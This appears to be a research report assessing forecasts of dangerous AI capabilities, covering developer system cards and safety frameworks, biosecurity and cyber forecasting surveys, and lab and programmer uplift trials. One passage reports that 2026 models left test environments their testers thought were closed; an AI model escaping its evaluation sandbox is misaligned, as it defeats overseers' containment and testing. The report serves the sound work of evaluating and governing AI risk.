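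Later results don't settle whether faster growth will continue. According to its system card, Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests but far better than Claude Opus 4.8, which belongs to a weaker class of models. On one set of simulated attacks, Mythos 5 completed 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%.

Anthropic introduced the index with Mythos Preview, so it had published no earlier forecast from the index to compare the model with. It did refit the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had at first looked like a break from the trend. This backtest is a sensible check for false alarms, but it is not a prediction made before the model was tested.

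### Expectations inside the company

Anthropic also had to judge whether Mythos Preview could replace its researchers or greatly speed up their work. The company's automated research tasks no longer helped with this, because recent models had exceeded nearly all of the scores below which a model was supposed to be safely under the threshold. Anthropic calls this "the expected outcome for a model at this capability level". It may have expected this, but it first stated the expectation when it reported the result.

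Those tasks also show how much elicitation matters. On one that asks a model to make a program run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with standard software around it, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with experimental software, so the setup made a bigger difference than the new model did. On another of the tasks, writing a compiler, Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5.

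In a survey of 18 Anthropic staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more made something close to a forecast, giving it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with the respondents, as happened with an earlier model. The three months ended in July, but grading the forecast would require an agreed test of what counts as a replacement.

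In the first weeks of use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up on these claims, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it could have found overestimates but not contributions that everyone had missed.

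Anthropic's technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the uplift staff reported. Later evidence could prove this estimate wrong, which makes it more useful than most statements in the card. But progress also depends on hiring, computing power and luck, so even a sudden acceleration would not show how much of it the model had caused.

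The jump also weakened an argument Anthropic had relied on for safety. Anthropic had reasoned that previous models showed no sign of pursuing harmful goals of their own, and that similar training should produce similar models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview differed more from its predecessor than earlier releases had from theirs.

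Testers were also wrong about their own test environments. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI left environments that their testers had believed were closed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### OpenAI's announcements

OpenAI has been more willing to announce in advance that a danger level is near. Its safety framework has two main levels. A model at "High" could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a model at "Critical" could create new ones. The table compares OpenAI's statements with a similar decision by Anthropic.

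| Date | What the developer announced | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it can't rule out that they are needed | Precaution |
| June 2025 | OpenAI expects coming models to reach High in biology | Expectation |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a computer, as High in biology | Precaution |
| December 2025 | OpenAI is planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity | Planning assumption |
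| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Open question |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at Critical | Finding |

A model got the High label within a month of OpenAI's June 2025 statement. The statement compares well with the AI Digest survey, whose median respondent had thought a higher weapons rating unlikely in 2025. But OpenAI had its own test results and probably knew a good deal about the model it was about to release. It also decided whether to apply the label, and so whether its prediction came true. When it applied the label, it said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

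The December statement isn't really a forecast. A company can prepare for a capability level without thinking its models are likely to reach it, and "could reach" would remain true even if the next five models all fell short. OpenAI's August statement that Critical could not be ruled out isn't really a forecast either, because it would have been right whether or not Astra turned out to be Critical.

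Astra is still the strongest of these cases because it ended in a definite finding. OpenAI warned of the possibility 25 days before it reached a conclusion, and held back some internal work on the model in the meantime. The warning was useful, but it was weak as an advance prediction because OpenAI gave no probability and testing had already raised the question.

### Why a precaution can't count as a hit

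A precautionary label records a decision to act as if a model had crossed a threshold. That decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability, p, that the model has crossed it. Suppose applying safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit whether or not they are needed, and lacking them when they are needed causes a loss of 20. The expected loss without safeguards is 20p, so the developer should apply them whenever p is above 1/20, or 5%.

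Suppose the developer tests ten models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having crossed the threshold. It should apply safeguards to all ten, although on average only one will need them, and there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none will. If someone graded the labels as predictions, the developer would look like a poor forecaster, even though its beliefs were perfectly calibrated and it made the right decision every time.

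Another developer might apply the same label because it is 95% sure. Outsiders can't tell the two labels apart, and a Brier score could only be calculated from the unpublished probabilities. Counting both labels as correct predictions would treat caution as foresight, but it would be just as wrong to count them as false alarms when no harm follows, because the safeguards may have prevented the harm.

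Often nobody finds out whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. A year later, it wrote that it was still hard to be confident whether a model could significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, but it applied strong safeguards to Mythos Preview for that risk anyway. The company also says it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold when its safeguards already keep the risk low. That is a reasonable use of a safety team's time, but it leaves forecasters without an answer to compare their predictions with.

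### Models that disappointed

Developers are also sometimes disappointed by a new model, but these cases are poorly documented.

In November 2024, press reports based on unnamed sources described a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, as a smaller improvement than the company had hoped for. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. On the day of the release, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, warned that GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model and would not "crush benchmarks". He was right, but he already knew the test results. Any higher hopes that the model failed to meet are known only from the press reports.

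Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, is a similar case. In April 2025, Meta published some of its scores while it was still in training and claimed that it beat leading competitors on several science and mathematics tests. In May, the *Wall Street Journal*, again citing unnamed people, reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Nobody outside Meta knows what score the company had hoped for. Meta still had not released Behemoth by April 2026, when it introduced Muse Spark, the successor to the Llama 4 models.

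These reports probably reflect real disappointment, since a company rarely previews a flagship model it doesn't intend to release. But we can't tell from them how common disappointment is, because a developer can abandon a weak model before announcing it or give it a less ambitious name. The models that reach the public therefore make developers' attempts look more successful than they were overall.

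A developer can also be right about a capability but wrong about its effects. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its full GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to produce large amounts of convincing false text. The model could write such text, but Understanding AI considers the concern overblown. Anthropic has much more direct evidence for its fears about Mythos Preview, including thousands of serious flaws found in real software. Even so, test results are weak evidence of how many attackers will use a model or how quickly defenders will repair their systems.

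### Forecasts with dates and without

Anthropic has made two predictions about when other models will match Mythos Preview. In April, Graham said that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at that level would be widely available in six to 12 months.

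Both forecasts have dates, but neither defines the level precisely. If matching the early version of Mythos Preview is enough, GPT-5.5 did so within weeks. If GPT-6 Astra is the first model that counts, the relevant date is 3 September, when it began to reach customers. That was just under five months after Graham spoke and about a month before his range began. "Widely available" is a stricter condition, because OpenAI restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group. A reader could therefore judge from the same model that the April forecast was too slow and the May forecast is still open.

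In 2025 Anthropic measured how much simulated money its models could steal by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The total was doubling every 1.1 months, and the company expected the trend to level off eventually but didn't say when. Growth has since sped up, with the total doubling every 0.7 months among models from Opus 4.5 onwards, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau hasn't arrived. The prediction may still prove correct, but without a date it can't be proved wrong, and it didn't help anyone plan for 2026. The updated test also had only 12 contracts, and Mythos Preview exploited all of them, so the test can't measure further progress in the number of contracts a model can exploit.

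### How few developers publish numbers

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 and Meta's for Llama 3 are still the clearest examples of a large developer publishing a predicted result for a named model alongside the actual result. These forecasts covered training loss or ordinary benchmarks. For dangerous capabilities, developers have mostly used words such as "likely", "expect" and "cannot rule out" instead of specific predicted results.

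Developers have reasons not to publish their predictions. Competitors can learn from a predicted score how strong a developer expects its next model to be, and a wrong prediction is embarrassing. A prediction that a model will be dangerous could also prompt regulators to intervene before there is anything to test. A developer could avoid informing competitors early by giving its predictions to an outside evaluator before testing and publishing them with the system card.

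Anthropic could fairly easily use its index to forecast a new model's score before testing, by reading the expected value off the trend line, adding an interval, and adjusting both for anything unusual about the training run. It has calculated that the unadjusted line would have been too low by 5.8 points for Mythos Preview and 1.0 for Opus 4.7. Only a forecast written down in February could have shown whether Anthropic's own researchers, who had seen the early signs in training, would have predicted Mythos Preview's score more accurately.

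## How well do experts predict dangerous knowledge and practical help?

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. In the winter of 2024–25, the median respondent to a survey of biologists, biosecurity specialists and forecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a model did so within months. In a later survey, respondents expected language models to help novices in the laboratory much more than the models did. One explanation is that experts underestimate test scores but overestimate how much a high-scoring model helps people in practice. A trial with programmers also fits that explanation. But part of the error in the laboratory forecasts came from overestimating what novices could do without AI.

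### A virology test

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Both groups also estimated when language models would reach certain capabilities and how that chance would change if they did.

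One of these capabilities was outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. The median expert thought that AI with this capability would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that this answer led the researchers to check, with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, whether any model had already reached the threshold. They found that OpenAI's o3 had.

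According to TIME's *Is AI Making the Next Pandemic More Likely?*, the survey ran from December to February and the researchers tested the models in April 2025. The median forecast was therefore more than five and a half years too late. Models could probably also give strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats, a second capability on the list.

The separate check against teams was necessary because the existing human scores came from individuals. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their declared areas of expertise. The o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on their matched questions. That doesn't show it would beat the best of five teams. If each team had four members (an invented number), there would be a 71% chance that at least one of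 the 20 people could outperform o3 alone, and teams can also pool their knowledge.

Some of the forecasting error was about what models could already do. According to SecureBio, models first outperformed human virologists in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. The test was new, so respondents, much like the forecasters who guessed far too low on MATH in 2021, had no published series of scores to extrapolate from. Respondents to AI Digest's survey also expected OpenAI to give a model its "High" rating for biological risk later than it did, although OpenAI applied that rating as a precaution.

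Google DeepMind commissioned a broader set of forecasts for its 2024 paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Professional forecasters expected models to score highly on the paper's tests between 2025 and 2029, depending on the capability. Each capability's forecast has to be graded separately, because a high score in 2026 would match a forecast of 2026 but come three years earlier than a forecast of 2029. Grading also requires later scores on the same tests, so a model's success on another institution's hacking test doesn't show whether DeepMind's cybersecurity forecast was right.

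### A trial in the laboratory

Knowing the answers to a virology test is different from being able to do the lab work. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities in biology, studied this difference in a randomised trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Everyone had an equipped laboratory, 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts, but no protocols or human guidance.

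Three of the study's five tasks formed the core of a procedure that models how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. In those three, participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that can't replicate by itself. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three. Four of the 77 people with language models did so, compared with five of the 76 without.

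Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The ratio in the table is the success rate with language models divided by the success rate without them.

| Source of the figure | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
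| 30 biosecurity experts, median | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% | Not reported |
| 17 virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All 77 respondents, median | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Researchers' assumption when choosing the sample size | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Parry and colleagues don't give separate medians for the biosecurity experts. The medians for biosecurity experts and virologists combined were 20% without language models and 40% with them.

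The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and the virologists were furthest from them. Of the 15 respondents with the most accurate forecasts across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Superforecasters' caution had made their forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate in the 2022 tournament, but it would help in a trial where most people fail. It is therefore hard to tell whether they understood the laboratory work better or just tend to give lower numbers.

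The ranking also depends on which prediction is graded. Virologists greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, but their medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by only a third. That is closer to the result than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. This comparison is rough because the ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio a typical respondent had in mind.

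The groups of forecasters were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The clearest difference was between the virologists and everyone else in their forecasts for the trial group with language models (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts, the three groups of forecasters stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the samples. The virologists were probably the least accurate group here, but 17 people and one trial are weak evidence about virologists in general.

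### What four successes can show

Because so few participants succeeded, the trial provides much better evidence about the success rates than about the effect of language models. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 12.8% for the true success rate. The overall forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' forecast of 16% are both above that range. If the true rate had been 16%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time.

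The interval for the group without language models runs from about 2% to 15%. It includes the overall forecast of 12% and the superforecasters' 8%, but not the virologists' 30%.

The ratio is much less certain. Hong and colleagues estimate it at 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every predicted ratio in the table. Language models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial shows that respondents expected far too many successes with language models, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about the proportional benefit.

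Hong and colleagues had planned for a larger effect and higher success rates. With the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A result of "no significant difference" was therefore likely even if language models doubled the odds.

The separate tasks give more information because more people completed them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the success rates.

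| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks. The evidence was strongest for growing cells, where the p-value was 0.059. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was statistically significant, but leaving people out after randomisation can make the two groups less comparable.

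Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. The pooled estimate is close to the ratio implied by the virologists' medians.

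The forecasts may have been high partly because respondents underestimated how quickly the chance of success falls when someone has to complete several hard tasks. If the three tasks were independent and equally difficult, a 27% chance of completing all of them would require a 65% chance on each. Of the three, only growing cells was that easy. GPT-5 often made the same mistake when it predicted benchmark scores. The researchers also misjudged growing cells, which they expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. It was much easier than the other two tasks.

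### Experienced programmers

Predictions were even further off in METR's 2025 trial with software developers. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. It randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Economists, machine-learning experts and the developers predicted how the tools would change the time needed.

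| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, before the trial | −24% |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a job that takes developers 100 minutes without AI, the economists predicted 61 minutes with it, but the measured result was equivalent to 119 minutes. The interval around that result ran from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown could have been very small, but the whole interval is far from the experts' forecasts.

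The developers' own error is more surprising, because even after doing the work they still believed that AI had saved them time. Asking users how much a model helps them is therefore a poor way to grade a forecast. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, participants with language models came to think the models less helpful between the second and eighth weeks, while participants without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

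METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests that the slowdown didn't last. For developers who returned from the first trial, METR estimated that AI reduced the time needed by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

Both estimates are unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, so METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger. The experts' forecasts of a 38% or 39% reduction were far off for early 2025 but may have been closer for the following year, since the interval for returning developers nearly reaches them.

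### Do experts expect too much from high scores?

The three comparisons suggest raising experts' forecasts of test scores and lowering their forecasts of practical help. Models are likely to help novices less than their test scores suggest because experts write the questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and participants with models asked for the correct materials about as often as those without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn things from watching someone handle cells that they can't learn from text.

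Poor elicitation is another possible cause. About 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. But participants who used the models more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells.

The rule explains less than it seems to, because most of the respondents' error came from overestimating how often novices succeed at laboratory work without AI. If respondents had known that 6.6% of the internet-only group would succeed and had kept their predicted ratio of 2.25, they would have forecast about 15% for the group with language models instead of 27%. That removes more than half of the error. For the virologists, the same correction gives 8.8% instead of 40% and removes about 90% of the error.

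The correction matters less if respondents thought in percentage points instead of ratios. They expected language models to add 15 points. Adding 15 points to the true baseline gives 21.6%, which removes only a quarter of the error. Parry and colleagues' medians can't show whether respondents thought in points or ratios.

Forecasters also overestimate practical effects outside AI. Hong and colleagues cite research by Della Vigna and Vivalt, who found that forecasts of treatment effects in social science studies are too high on average.

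Tasks done on a computer provide strong evidence against a general gap between scores and practical help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that interval is slightly above the top of the interval for the laboratory trial's main measure. High scores can therefore turn into substantial help when the task resembles the test and requires no manual skill.

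But novices with language models still did worse than the models did alone, so the models' full ability didn't carry over to their users. The result also has no matching set of forecasts, so we can't tell from it whether experts would have overestimated or underestimated how much the models help.

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI's effects outside tests as well. AI Digest's respondents predicted only about half the revenue that leading AI companies reached by the end of 2025. Revenue measures what customers will pay rather than how much the models help them, but it depends on people finding the models useful in practice. Lowering every forecast about effects outside tests would have made this one less accurate.

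The three forecasts also came from different people and answered different kinds of question. One was a date for crossing a threshold, another a percentage of novices, and the third a change in working time. Respondents in the laboratory study made their forecasts after o3's virology result had become public, so some may have raised their estimates because earlier experts had been too cautious. With so few independent cases, the rule is a reasonable guess about where the next error will be, but it is too weak to justify adjusting a forecast by a particular amount.

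Experts' estimates of epidemic risk suggest that they treat scores and practical help as different kinds of evidence. In the virology study, the median expert had said that a model matching the top team would raise the annual risk fivefold, to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues' respondents, who answered after a model had done so, still put the 2028 risk at 0.3%. They were a different panel and were asked about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the virology score seems to have alarmed experts less once a model had achieved it than it did in advance.

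Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. The respondents seem to have considered practical help relevant to the danger but far from decisive.

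### What the trial can say about newer models

The trial measured how much mid-2025 models helped untrained people over eight weeks, and a real attempt could be easier or harder. Active Site provided the materials and equipment, which someone working alone would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. But in an account published by METR (2026), a member of the trial team warns that many users may take longer to learn how to use a model well, and that other developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. The trial also didn't include experts who already know the techniques, and they might benefit more than novices.

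Trials also take too long to keep up with releases. AI companies launched four new frontier models while this trial was running, and the whole project took four people more than a year. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check models in between. Low benchmark scores used to be good evidence that a model couldn't help much, but models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that even benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skills miss many real-world difficulties, so it is hard to know how much risk very high scores indicate.

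Scores have continued to rise. On SecureBio's test of laboratory work with human pathogens, every model tested in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48.3% and 61%. The expert reference score is 31%, which is above the median for biologists answering questions in their own fields. The evidence on practical help is older. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the mid-2025 trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by October 2026.

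After seeing the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, the only result inside that range is five successes, so a new trial of the same size would barely distinguish between these forecasts. It could, however, show whether respondents have overcorrected and now predict too few successes. If 20 people succeeded, the rate would be 26%, almost exactly what the original respondents had predicted for 2025.

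## When can an expectation about a model count as assurance evidence?

An expectation about a model is usually good enough evidence for preparing safeguards early, and it can help a developer decide what to test. It is rarely good enough to replace a test, because an underestimate may then go unnoticed until after release. Current frameworks mostly reflect this difference, using predictions to add precautions and schedule tests but allowing lighter testing only for a model that closely resembles an earlier one. No method of predicting dangerous capabilities has a long enough record to justify relying on predictions much more than this. Even if a method's first five upper bounds all held, the method might still be right only 55% of the time.

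### Where predictions enter a safety case

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on the first argument, inability, which depends most directly on what a model can do.

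*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack capabilities, which is called an inability argument. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm and derives from these "proxy tasks" that stand in for real attacks. It then decides how to test the model on the tasks and uses the results as evidence for the argument.

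The evidence in this argument comes from tests, but the conclusion has to hold for months of later use, so the developer also needs a prediction. Suppose a model scores 30% on the proxy tasks, and the developer considers 50% dangerous. The argument works only if better prompting and tools won't add 20 points while people are using the model. Gains that large can happen; a better setup added almost 30 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on one software test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

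Anthropic has relied on a prediction of this kind. It said it believed the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low. In a discussion of the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a staff member corrected this, writing that under-elicitation had been significant but the model was too far below the thresholds for better elicitation to matter much. That argument is reasonable for a weak model, but it becomes less convincing as models approach the thresholds, unless the developer also gets better at estimating how much performance its testers have missed.

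Buhl and colleagues doubt that inability arguments will remain the main focus of safety cases, because models will eventually cross dangerous thresholds. Developers will still need capability predictions after that, since a control argument, for instance, assumes that the model can't get round the controls.

Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers in other industries keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system, and that they assess how confident they are in its claims. By that standard, a developer who used a prediction in an AI safety case would need to state their confidence in it and revise the prediction as results came in.

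### Three uses and the cost of a mistake

The same prediction can be adequate for one purpose and dangerous for another.

| Use | Cost if the prediction is too high | Cost if it is too low | What can still reveal a low prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting safeguards early | Unnecessary work or delay | Safeguards arrive late | The tests before release |
| Choosing what to test, and when | Wasted tests | A capability goes untested for a while | Open-ended testing, or the next scheduled test |
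| Replacing a test | The developer runs a test it didn't need | The model goes out without safeguards it needs | Monitoring after release |

An underestimate does the most harm in the last row because it removes the test that would have exposed it.

### Starting safeguards early

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter define tiers of capability for most major risks. For each of those risks, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. Developers must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

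METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such an estimate might look like. The template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until a developer exceeds its current tier. METR offers it as an example and doesn't necessarily consider it ideal.

Developers need these dates because they have to put some safeguards in place before the model exists. Under METR's template, before a developer develops a model that reaches the cyberattack tier, it must be able to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model. If the developer waited for test results, the dangerous model would already be on poorly protected computers.

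The early part of the developer's forecast matters more than the median. Suppose the 10th percentile for the model's arrival is four months, the median is 12 months, and the security work takes eight months. If the developer planned around the median, it would wait four months before starting the work, but its own forecast gives a 10% chance that the model will exist by then. Even if it starts today, there is a chance of between 10% and 50% that the model will arrive before the work is finished.

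Under the European Union's code, developers must also act before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. They consider both expected and measured capabilities when deciding which attackers to defend against. These provisions do not let a developer skip testing because it expects a model to be weak.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives expectations a more direct role. One way its models can cross the threshold for automated AI research is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, normally grows ninefold in a year. At double the rate it would grow 81-fold, because two years of progress would happen in one.

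An expectation can therefore trigger the threshold before any result does. But Anthropic also uses an expectation to set the baseline. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without much help from AI and the rate it would expect without that help. If it expected 16-fold growth instead of ninefold, doubling the rate would mean 256-fold growth. Overestimating normal progress would make the threshold harder to reach, so a high prediction isn't always cautious.

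The same is true of Anthropic's predictions about competitors. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Overestimating competitors could therefore remove a reason to delay.

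OpenAI's published framework includes less about timing. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed forecasting catastrophic risks among the company's aims. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework gives no date by which the company expects to reach a new tier. However, that document is a public summary, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

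Relying on test results alone can leave very little time to build safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of internal test results and expert assessments, and announced it the next day. A developer that started building safeguards only then would have to hold the model back until they were ready.

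CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting of the code's signatories at which participants considered combining companies' forecasts into an industry-wide view. This could reveal a company whose forecast dates are unusually late. But companies share methods and information, so their errors may be similar. An industry forecast also doesn't show when any one company will reach a tier.

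### Choosing what to test, and when

Under the European Union's code, developers gather information about general trends, including forecasts of computing use and algorithmic efficiency, and use it to design their tests. They must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. Developers need both, because they can only use a forecast to test for abilities that someone has thought of.

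Rules about when to test also rely on predictions. A developer that waits six months between tests is assuming that nothing dangerous will appear in between. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic once planned to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold since its last comprehensive assessment, and to carry out a new one if either had happened. A critic called "routinely" too loose and said Anthropic should commit to an assessment at least every six months.

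Which of the two limits comes first depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, fourfold growth takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. At 81-fold growth a year, the compute limit brings the assessment forward to 3.8 months. METR's template suggests lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, or every 3.8 months at the slower rate and every 1.9 months at the faster one. It also suggests testing after each stage of post-training and before giving a model new tools.

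Predictions are easier to defend across a twofold increase in compute than a fourfold one. Forecasts of gains from reinforcement learning were reliable up to about twice the compute, and only for mathematics and average scores. By fine-tuning small models, researchers have predicted new abilities in models trained with up to four times the compute, but only on tasks they had already chosen.

The right interval between tests also depends on how close the last model was to the threshold. In METR's template, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The UK's AI Security Institute has made two estimates of how quickly the length of tasks that models solve 80% of the time doubles: every eight months and every 4.7 months. If the length they solve half the time grows at the same rate, a six-month gap would be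 safe only if the last model's limit was below 4.8 hours on the slower trend or 3.3 hours on the faster one. Two models soon beat both trends, so even 3.3 hours might have been too close to the threshold.

The main text of Anthropic's current policy does not set a compute multiple that triggers retesting. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If Anthropic underestimates a released model, it might not do the separate analysis, and would have to correct the mistake in its next regular report.

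OpenAI leaves itself more discretion. It may run lighter tests "from time to time", for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed. Underestimating a model's capabilities could delay these tests too, because a developer that expects no change has less reason to run them.

### Standing in for a test

Under the European Union's code, developers have fewer requirements to meet for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, they don't have to give outside evaluators the usual free access after release or publish a summary of their report on the model.

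Under METR's template, a developer may run lighter tests and reduce outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model and a reference model meet certain conditions. The reference model must have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before 10 July 2025, and the developer must know it well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date capability benchmarks. The developer must also know of no other difference that could foreseeably raise the risk.

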